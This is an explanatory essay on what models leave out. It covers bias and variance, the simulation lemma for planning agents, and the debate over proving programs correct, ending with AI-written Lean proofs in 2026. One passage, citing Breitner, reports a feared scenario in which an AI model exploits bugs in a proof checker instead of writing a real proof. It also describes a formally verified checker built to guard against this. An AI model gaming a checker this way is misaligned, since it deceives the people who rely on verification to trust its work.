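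The simple model uses one average for all the routes. That average is based on 100 observations, so its variance is only 100/100 = 1, but it is biased for any route that differs from the rest. The squared bias averages 4 × 19/20 = 3.8 across the routes, slightly less than 4 because each route contributes to the overall average. The total error is 4.8, less than a quarter of the detailed model's.

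With 100 observations for each route, the detailed model's error falls to 100/100 = 1. The simple model's variance falls to 100/2,000 = 0.05, but its bias remains, so its total error is 3.85. The two models are equally good at 25 observations per route, which is the noise variance divided by the variance between routes. The simple model is better only with fewer observations than that.

The company can do better than either by moving each route's own average part of the way towards the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. The best weight for the route's own average is 4/(4 + 100/n), where n is the number of observations per route. This weight is one sixth with five observations and four fifths with 100.

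| Observations per route | Separate averages | One pooled average | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.85 | 0.8 |

The figures for shrinkage assume that the company knows both variances. In practice it would have to estimate them, and would lose some of the advantage.

All these errors are averages over routes, so they don't show how well a model predicts delays on unusual ones. Suppose roadworks make one route's delays 6 minutes longer than the overall average. With five observations per route, the pooled estimate for that route has an expected squared error of 36 + 1 = 37, while a separate average would have 20. The pooled model is better for the company as a whole but worse for passengers on that route, which is the loss of sensitivity that concerned Smith.

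Belkin and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, found that error on new data often rises as a machine-learning model approaches the size at which it can fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. The error of such models can still be decomposed into bias and variance, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to the variance.

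### What a wrong model costs a planner

An agent plans ahead by using its model to predict the result of one action, then of the next, and so on. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the *simulation lemma*, which puts an upper limit on how far a model's errors can distort the agent's estimate of a plan's value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains the original result and improves on it.

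At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by gᵗ, where g is a number below 1 called the discount factor. The value of a plan is its expected total discounted reward, which is at most 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g). This limit is 10 when g is 0.9 and 100 when g is 0.99, and it is also about how many steps ahead the agent in effect looks.

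Suppose the agent's model has the rewards exactly right but the transition probabilities slightly wrong. For each state and action, the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities. Let e be the largest such distance across all states and actions. If e is 0.001, the model puts at most 0.0005 of the probability on the wrong next states, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1 and so the overestimates and underestimates each make up half of the distance.

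Let D be the largest difference, over all states, between a plan's true value and its value in the model. The limit on D follows in four steps.

1. A plan's value is the immediate reward plus g times the expected value of the next state. The model has the reward right, so any difference comes from the next state.
2. Some of the difference arises because the model misplaces up to e/2 of the probability. Moving that probability from the best possible state to the worst changes the expected value by at most e/2 × 1/(1 − g). After discounting, this contributes at most ge/(2(1 − g)).
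3. The rest arises because the model also misjudges the value of the next state, by at most D. After discounting, this contributes at most gD.
4. Therefore D ≤ ge/(2(1 − g)) + gD. Subtracting gD from both sides and dividing by 1 − g gives

D ≤ ge/(2(1 − g)²).

When e is 0.001, the limit is 0.45 percent of the maximum value if g is 0.9, and about 5 percent if g is 0.99. An agent with the higher g looks ten times as far ahead, and its limit is about eleven times as large.

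For agents that look much further ahead, the formula gives impossible results because it adds newly misplaced probability at every step until the total exceeds 100 percent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the model still has in the right place, which is at least (1 − e/2)ᵗ after t steps. With exact rewards, their limit on the error, as a share of the maximum value, is (ge/2)/(1 − g + ge/2).

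| Discount factor | Steps ahead | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.95% | 4.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 500% | 83% |

(All figures are for e = 0.001.)

Both limits describe the worst case. Lobel and Parr prove that theirs cannot be lowered, because they construct a case that reaches it. In that case, the real machine stays in a good state forever and earns 1 at every step. In the model, it has a probability of e/2 at each step of falling into a state where it earns nothing and which it can never leave. The model's errors are all in the same direction. In most real problems, some errors cancel out and some accidents are reversible, so the difference between modelled and real earnings is smaller.

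A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes what the agent does. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimated value in its model may undervalue the best plan and overvalue the one it picks. Each of these two errors is at most the limit in the table, so the agent loses at most twice that limit.

### Why a poor model favours shorter plans

An agent with a poor model can sometimes do better by giving later rewards less weight in its planning than they really have. It then ignores some of those rewards, but relies less on predictions that are probably wrong. The lemma gives a rough idea of the best compromise. If rewards matter over about 100 steps but the agent plans over only h steps, its loss is at most (100 − h) + e(h² − h), where 100 − h covers the rewards it ignores and e(h² − h) is twice the lemma's original limit. This is lowest when h is about 1/(2e), which is 10 steps if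 e is 0.05 and 50 steps if e is 0.01. If e is 0.005 or less, the agent should plan over all 100 steps. These figures minimise a pessimistic limit, not the actual loss, so they are reliable only in showing that the agent should plan fewer steps ahead when e is larger.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained the effect as a form of overfitting, in which a learner mistakes chance patterns in its data for real ones. When an agent looks only one step ahead, few plans can be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. As it looks further ahead, more plans become candidates, and one of them is more likely to look best by chance. In the researchers' experiments on small, randomly generated problems, the best discount factor for planning rose as the agent's model was built from more data. Similarly, the bus company's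 detailed model becomes the better one once there are enough observations.

Rathnam and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, showed that planning less far ahead is equivalent to distrusting all of a model's predictions equally. Suppose a planner replaces a tenth of every prediction with one fixed guess, which is the same for all states and actions. That tenth of the future no longer depends on what the agent does, so it cannot affect which action looks best. The planner will therefore choose exactly as if it had kept its original predictions and multiplied the discount factor by 0.9. But if the agent has tried one action a thousand times and another only twice, it should distrust its predictions about the second far more. The researchers found that shorter planning worked badly when data were uneven in this way.

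### How accurate a capable agent's model must be

Some agents seem to have no model. A machine can learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation without learning to predict what will happen. But in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, such a machine cannot become generally competent without indirectly learning a model. By *world model*, they mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. The term is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators.

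The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot often has to push a door that sometimes sticks, and an observer wants to infer from the robot's behaviour how often the door opens. The observer offers the robot two goals, and the robot's first action commits it to one of them. Both involve trying the door 100 times. The robot meets the first goal if the door opens at most 20 times, and the second if it opens more than 20 times. The observer then repeats the offer with 21 in place of 20, then 22, and so on. If the robot starts to prefer the "at most" goal at about 30, its choices imply that the door opens about 30 percent of the time. A robot with no information about the door would have to be extraordinarily lucky to choose well in all these cases.

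For an agent that can handle goals with up to n successive parts, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent would. With n = 101 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. The limit falls as the agent becomes more successful or can handle longer goals.

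For rare events, however, the bound on the error can be larger than the probability itself. With the same agent and P = 0.01, the error is at most 0.015. The agent could therefore be highly competent by this standard and still behave as if an event that happens once in 100 attempts never happened. Similarly, the theorem allows a capable warning system to have a model that leaves out the moon.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain such a model. They then tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions, which they trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the average error in the recovered model was low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

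The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. It shows that an observer could work out a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. The theorem takes the list of states as given. A robot whose goals concern rooms and doors needs accurate probabilities for them, but not for the dust on the floor. The result is therefore consistent with Smith's view that every model leaves things out.

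*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and for agents that cannot see everything. Surprisingly, it holds even for an agent that cannot tell any two states apart. Such an agent can succeed by moving at random after its first choice, because the goals have no time limit and concern the true states. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the goals had a time limit, and that it does fail if they concern only what the agent observes.

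An older argument for a similar conclusion, based on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, is weaker. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states, citing this theorem, that any system that interacts with the world must have a model of the relevant parts of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition, and nobody could learn anything about the world from its behaviour.

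### A slightly wrong model of a chaotic system

The physicists Levins described hoped that a small error in a model would lead to a small error in its conclusions. The simulation lemma supports this hope when the model's probabilities are nearly right and the agent does not look too far ahead. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) constructed a case in which a small error in the model leads to a large error in its conclusions.

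They imagined a pond in which the density of fish, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes from p to a new value at each step. A forecaster believes that the new value is 4p(1 − p). The true value is

4p(1 − p) × [0.9 + 0.08(1 + p − p²)].

The two formulas never differ by more than 0.005 over a single step. But the system is chaotic, which means that small differences usually grow until they are as large as the system allows. From a starting density of 0.3, the two formulas give these results:

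| Step | Forecaster's model | True density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.903 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

A small mistake in measuring the starting density would grow in much the same way, even with the correct formula. To allow for such mistakes, forecasters run the model from many slightly different starting points and report how often each outcome occurs. Frigg and colleagues did this with both the correct formula and the slightly wrong one. The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four steps, but after eight steps they were almost entirely separate. The forecaster's probabilities allowed for measurement errors but were still badly wrong, because every run used the same slightly wrong formula. In a simulated casino, a bookmaker who set odds from these probabilities risked ruin.

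The example does not contradict the simulation lemma, because the lemma measures error by the L1 distance between the predicted and true probability distributions over states. If the model predicts a density of exactly 0.500 and the true density is 0.495, the model has put all its probability on the wrong state. The L1 distance is then 2, the largest possible, even though the two densities are close, so the lemma gives no useful bound.

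Frigg and others have drawn sceptical conclusions from such cases about detailed long-range climate projections. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) disputed this in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments*. One chosen pair of formulas cannot show that small errors in a model's structure are usually so damaging. Climate projections also mostly concern averages over many years, and a model that cannot predict a system's state on a given day can still describe its long-run averages well. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall and colleagues (2019) concluded that the mathematical theorems that might support a general claim do not establish it. The pond example shows that a nearly correct model can give badly misleading probabilities within eight steps. To find out how often this happens in real forecasting, forecasters have to compare past forecasts with what happened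 for each system.

### Repairing a model by acting

If the forecaster at the pond could measure the density exactly after every step and start again from the new figure, no prediction would be wrong by more than 0.005. The formula would be no better, but its errors would not build up from step to step. The forecaster could also compare each prediction with the next measurement, notice that the formula tends to predict too many fish, and correct it. Frequent observation limits the errors from a wrong model and provides the data to improve it.

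Bloomfield and Rushby recommend designing self-driving cars on this principle. The car would use its model of the road to predict what its sensors should register next. It would use small differences between the prediction and the readings for routine corrections. A large difference, such as an unpredicted obstacle, would make it switch to slower reasoning or a different model. This helps only if the sensors can register what the model has left out. If the metal detectors at Smith's traffic lights miss a bicycle, for example, their readings cannot show that the model has left it out.

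Smith wrote that to learn from its actions, an agent needs adequate senses, the ability to judge what it senses, the resources to revise its ideas, and "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes and failures". The worst case for the simulation lemma shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a machine has a 0.0005 chance at each step of falling into a state where it earns no reward. If it takes ten steps on average to get out, it loses only about 0.5 percent of its reward, however far ahead its owners look. If it can never get out, an owner who looks 1,000 steps ahead loses a third of the expected value, and one who looks 10,000 steps ahead loses five sixths.

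When a first mistake would do too much harm, designers have to find the gaps in a model before using it. They can test it on harmless cases, as the industrial robot's makers could by letting the robot drop a few wheels. They cannot do this for a defence against a full-scale nuclear attack, and Smith warned that simulations are no substitute. A simulation is also built on a model, so it cannot reveal what that model leaves out. The Thule station's program would have passed a test that simulated the sky without a moon.

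Another precaution is to let a simpler system overrule a more detailed one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car whose main system recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency braking system with a basic radar detects only an obstruction, and brakes hard. Engineers can check the emergency system much more thoroughly, because its model contains little more than distances, speeds and the way the car brakes. But it cannot tell a box from a boulder, so it will sometimes brake unnecessarily and may cause a rear-end collision.

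Braking unnecessarily is usually a tolerable mistake for a car. A missile warning system has no safe option like this, because ignoring a real attack or responding to a false one could be catastrophic. More time would help, since officers could compare the warning with other evidence, as they did in 1960. Smith therefore suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down.

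## What a proof of correctness establishes

Nobody could have tested a missile defence against a real attack, so its designers might have hoped to prove it correct instead. A program is correct in this sense if it meets its specification. Smith thought "correct" was the wrong word and used a short arithmetic program to explain why.

### A proven program that returns 1 and 14

Smith imagines a programmer who wants to split a number into two factors. The specification is:

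Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

This doesn't help someone who wants the factors of 5,332,114, so the program has to supply a method. Smith suggests trying numbers until some work. For example, the program could divide C by 1, then 2, then 3, and stop when a division leaves no remainder. It would return the divisor as A and the quotient as B.

Smith omits the proof, but it is short for this version. The program stops only when A divides C exactly, and B is C divided by A, so A × B = C. The program always stops, because every whole number has at least one divisor.

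The programmer then tries the program on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. Every whole number is divisible by 1, so the program always stops at its first attempt. The proof contains no mistake, but the programmer forgot to require that neither factor be 1.

Adding that condition is not enough, because −1 and −14 also multiply to 14. The programmer could ask for whole numbers greater than 1, but no program can meet that specification when C is a prime such as 13. To complete the specification, the programmer would also have to state what the program should do with primes.

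### The refrigerator contract

Smith's other example is a contract with a refrigerator supplier. The buyer asks for an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a power consumption of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. These terms might allow a cool plastic bag, a machine that weighs more than a ton, or one that throws out projectiles whenever someone opens the door.

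The contract is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will get warmer than 6 degrees if its owner unplugs it or runs a toaster inside it. The buyer could add clauses about proper use, but would then have to anticipate customers who run the machine upside down, spin it at high speed or take it into space. People fill such gaps in a contract with common sense, but Smith noted that the computer programs of 1985 did not have any.

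### Relative consistency

Smith concluded that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He proposed calling this "relative consistency", and considered the usual name "somewhere between misleading and immoral". If an attempted proof fails, the specification is as likely to be wrong as the program, and in practice people adjust both until they agree. Smith still thought such proofs useful, because programmers have to spell out their model to attempt one and often discover mistakes like the missing condition as they do.

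The new name understates what a proof shows. Two descriptions are consistent if both could be true together, but a proof of correctness establishes that any system obeying the program must satisfy the specification, whatever the input. For example, it shows that the factoring program will never return a pair with the wrong product, which nobody could establish by trying numbers one at a time.

Smith also wrote that specifications tend to be as complicated and as full of mistakes as programs. This is true of many business systems, but some specifications are far shorter than the programs that meet them. People can check a short specification carefully and rely on the proof to show that the program meets it.

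### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked program verification before Smith did, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they find mistakes by explaining a proof to colleagues, sending it to referees, restating it in their own terms and using it in further work. In 1879, Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In 1945, *Time* magazine announced that Rademacher had solved the Riemann hypothesis, but his solution turned out to be wrong.

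De Millo and his co-authors thought proofs about programs would never receive such attention, because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED", which the programmer would have to accept on faith. They predicted that the message would never appear for real programs, because anything large and complex that people make is imperfect.

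Supporters of verification hoped to build up proofs of large systems from proofs of small algorithms. De Millo and colleagues replied that large systems are not made of small algorithms. By one estimate, more than half the code in such systems consisted of user interfaces and error messages, which have no tidy specification. The French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates. Programmers also change real systems constantly, and a proof of one version may not apply to the next. People's requirements start out informal, and the step of turning them into a formal specification cannot itself be formal. Smith's factoring example illustrates the same problem.

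The logician Jon Barwise was more hopeful. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), he pointed out that programmers can divide programs into modules to make them easier to verify, that the proofs seldom require much ingenuity, and that computers could help to check them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies the last point to proofs written by AI. Even if the AI produces nonsense, a small checking program will reject any invalid proof and make the AI try again, so people have to trust the checker but not the AI.

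Large proofs have succeeded, despite the prediction that they never would. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists two landmarks from 2005: Georges Gonthier's machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, in about 60,000 lines, and CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor) with a machine-checked proof that it translates correctly. Such proofs took a lot of work. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

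AI has since made proofs far easier to write. In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

The 1979 paper also warned against overconfidence in verification, and this warning has held up better. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for errors in running programs because they expected programmers to verify every program. De Millo and his co-authors compared this to the *Titanic*. People who believe a system cannot fail may leave out the safeguards that would limit the damage when it does.

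### Can anyone prove something about a physical machine?

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer rejected the social argument but reached a stronger conclusion. He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and he argued that people can know how a physical process will behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that program verification is impossible in principle.

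The article provoked angry letters and some careful replies, which Barwise summarises. Bevier and two colleagues answered that a physical logic gate behaves so much like the corresponding mathematical function that the difference hardly matters. They added that if mathematics could not describe physical things, physical science would be impossible too. Dobson and Randell thought that supporters had oversold verification, and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will run correctly for an explanation of why it must.

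Barwise accused many people in the dispute of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it describes. A theorem about a model of a computer applies to a real computer only as far as the model fits, but this is true of all applied mathematics. He thought models of computers fitted better than most, because people build computers and understand them fairly well. A computer's surroundings are much harder to model. A model of the user might have to cover their beliefs about the program, their wishes and their skill with a mouse. Barwise cited Smith on this point and wrote that modelling the solar system would be easy in comparison.

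The engineer Edward Lee develops the point about built things, notably in *Plato and the Nerd* (2017). A scientist changes a model until it fits the world, but an engineer can also change the device until it fits the model. A chip manufacturer, for example, can throw away chips that don't behave as designed. This is a good answer to Fetzer, and it also weakens Smith's argument as it applies inside the computer. It does not help with things that engineers don't build, such as patients, cyclists and the moon.

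In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (March 2025), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson replies that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer), do not think so, and they still test the code whose behaviour the proof assumes, the configurations the proof does not cover, how fast the kernel runs, and whether its functions are the ones they intended.

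Paulson adds that testing is not enough either. An experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car would handle a steep hill. Software can pass its tests and still fail under a very specific condition, like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### Ladkin on conditional proofs

Ladkin showed how to state a proof so that it allows for broken hardware. Suppose P describes what the system must do when its hardware works. Engineers can then prove the statement "either the hardware has failed or P". If the proof is sound and the system does not behave as P describes, its owners know to look for the fault in the hardware rather than the program.

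Ladkin treats human operators in the same way. Engineers can prove that a system will behave as required if its operators follow their instructions. He mentions that parts of the flight crew's manual for the Airbus A320 have a formal specification. Such a proof is as rigorous as one about a machine alone, although it is harder to ensure that the crew will follow the manual.

He agreed with Smith that wrong requirements were the weak point, and he found no similar device for them. Mathematical requirements are an exception. If a program has to find the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, for example, mathematics defines the right answer completely.

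Smith's factoring program shows that people can get even a mathematical requirement wrong, and Ladkin accepts that such mistakes can be hard to find. But the factoring specification is complete once it covers 0, 1, negative numbers, primes and all other whole numbers. The refrigerator's buyer can never finish a specification, because there is no complete list of what a refrigerator might do or what people might do to it.

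### Why no single method can check every program

Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, ask whether any method could determine, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. They begin with a result Alan Turing published in 1936. One specification is that a program must eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

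They then consider testing a program of 1,000 lines in which every tenth line makes a yes-or-no choice. With 100 choices, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths through the program, or about 10³⁰. At one test per second, trying them all would take about three trillion times the age of the universe.

This rules out exhaustive testing, but a proof does not have to follow each path. Suppose each of the 100 choices adds either 1 or 2 to a running total that starts at zero. There are still 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but we can tell without following any of them that the final total must lie between 100 and 200.

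Symons and Horner also offer a new proof that does not depend on Turing's result. It starts from a theorem of logic that the usual kinds of axioms for arithmetic are true of infinitely many mathematical structures, including some with extra numbers after all the ordinary ones. They argue that to verify a program that does arithmetic, someone would have to check it against every one of these structures, which would take forever. A reviewer objected that people who ask for a program to do arithmetic do not mean the structures with extra numbers. Symons and Horner reply that a specification could include them, and that a version of the argument works without them.

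A more basic weakness in the argument is its assumption that each structure needs a separate check. A single proof can cover infinitely many cases, as when schoolchildren prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. The conclusion that there is no general method does not depend on the new proof, because Turing's result already establishes it.

A particular program can be proved correct even though no general method exists. Symons and Horner describe the success of model checking, in which a computer determines whether any reachable state of a system violates the specification. Engineers have used it on hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states and on a system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes, where they found design errors that would have made some buildings less resistant. Very small programs can be tested completely, since ten yes-or-no choices give only 1,024 paths.

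### Where the bugs in verified software were

Two studies looked for bugs in verified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the translated versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

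The researchers found a few bugs in CompCert too, but only in parts that its proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert's formal description of a processor left out the size limit on a number inside an instruction, so the compiler produced instructions that the processor could not represent. The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could no longer find incorrect translations.

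Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 |
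| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified implementation of the protocols | 0 |

These results support both sides of the debate. The proofs seem to have prevented bugs, since ordinary compilers had many in the kind of code that CompCert's proof covered. But most of the remaining bugs were where Smith would have expected them, in the assumptions about everything outside the proof. The two bugs in the verification tools were different, because they could make a tool accept a proof it should reject. Neither study can show that the verified code had no bugs, because the researchers could test only some of the possible inputs.

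### The 2026 proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem published proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude wrote the proofs, which run to 180 million lines (Tom Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). Verification on this scale was previously impractical because it took experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). While writing the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

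The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. Each library has one or more small test programs, or entry points, that pass an input to some of its functions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 of these entry points. They establish that the compiled test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as reading outside the memory set aside for the data) or a failed assertion (a check written into the code).

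This holds for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no amount of random testing could have established it. But the result has three important limits:

- It concerns the test programs, and another program might use the same library in a different way.
- It applies to code compiled for a RISC-V processor, running in a mathematical model of that processor and of the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones use other processors.
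- It does not show that the libraries give the right answers. An image library that turned every photograph black could meet the specification, and so could Smith's program that returns 1 and 14.

The specification is useful partly because it is modest. Hardly anyone wants a program to crash, so nobody had to work out what the users of each of the 123 libraries wanted.

### When a machine proves the wrong statement

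Mathematicians increasingly write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains what readers must still check. One of his examples is a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, but someone might write it in Lean for all "natural numbers" a, b and c. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

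A mistake is more dangerous when it makes a statement easier to prove. In late 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online collection. Some published versions of the problem left out a condition, and the Lean statement followed one of them. This made the problem much easier, so the proof was valid but did not settle the harder version.

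Readers can also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of 290 such results did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. The checking still has value, since a sign error forced the retraction of three papers without Lean code.

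Definitions can mislead too. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one of which presents 1 as a prime number. Three of the files use misleading definitions or types and pass every automated check, so only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice. *An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design* (2026) acknowledges that the automatic checks on an AI-written physics library likewise cannot determine whether a formal statement has the intended physical meaning.

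### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They had checked four things, following Buzzard's advice:

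1. *The statement is the right one.* It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before. As Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, Alpöge therefore could not have tailored it to suit the proof.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file.
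3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the proof was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several checking programs, written independently in different programming languages, accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms.

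The fourth check mattered because Lean's own checker had contained bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had seen no AI do this without being asked, but he still built a checker that has been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming the standard axioms of set theory are sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

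To know what the 17 million lines prove, a reader needs to check little more than Mathlib's statement of the theorem and its definition of the zeta function. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is one half. (The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.) Many mathematicians have used Mathlib's definition of the zeta function to prove other results.

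Other theorems need much longer definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are a kind of algebraic structure. The Xena post reports that about 5,600 lines of AI-written code contain the definitions its statement depends on. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a hasty one could do lasting damage.

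Cornelißen noted two days after the release that nobody yet understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The checks nevertheless give mathematicians excellent reason to believe the theorem, so De Millo and his co-authors were wrong to argue that a verification is worthless unless people can read and understand it. Mathematicians still need to read and discuss the proof to learn why the theorem is true.

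### Smith's two objections today

Smith's objection about scale is much weaker now. In 1996 Ladkin thought it best to remain agnostic about whether verification could handle very large systems, and he was right to. Computers now check proofs with more lines than the ten million lines of code estimated for the Strategic Defense Initiative. But these are lines of proof rather than lines of the program being verified, and the largest projects prove either a theorem or a narrow property such as the absence of crashes. None of the 2026 proofs shows that a ten-million-line program does everything its users want. To prove that, someone would first have to write a specification of everything they want.

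The objection that a model can differ from the world still stands. Smith acknowledged that it applies less fully to mathematics, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence against it. Engineers can reduce the difference for processors by building them to fit the model, which is why a proof about compiled code can be useful. For a radar station, they would also need a model of the sky, and a proof would not reveal that this model left out the moon.

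## What reliability means and how it can come apart from being right

NORAD could not have learned from a proof how often the Thule station would raise false alarms, which is a question about the station's reliability. Calling a system "99 percent reliable" means very little without explaining what counts as a failure, where and how people will use the system, and for how long.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the engineering concept of reliability to AI. It holds that any reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The definition of failure must cover both the system's results and how it gets them. For example, an AI agent that books the right flight but sends the customer's passport number to a stranger has failed. If the owners change the model, its instructions or its tools,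 they have to test the affected parts again because the earlier evidence no longer covers them.

### Failures per hour, per demand and per mission

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe four common measures of reliability and related qualities:

| Measure | Meaning | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Failures per hour of operation | A system that continuously controls something dangerous |
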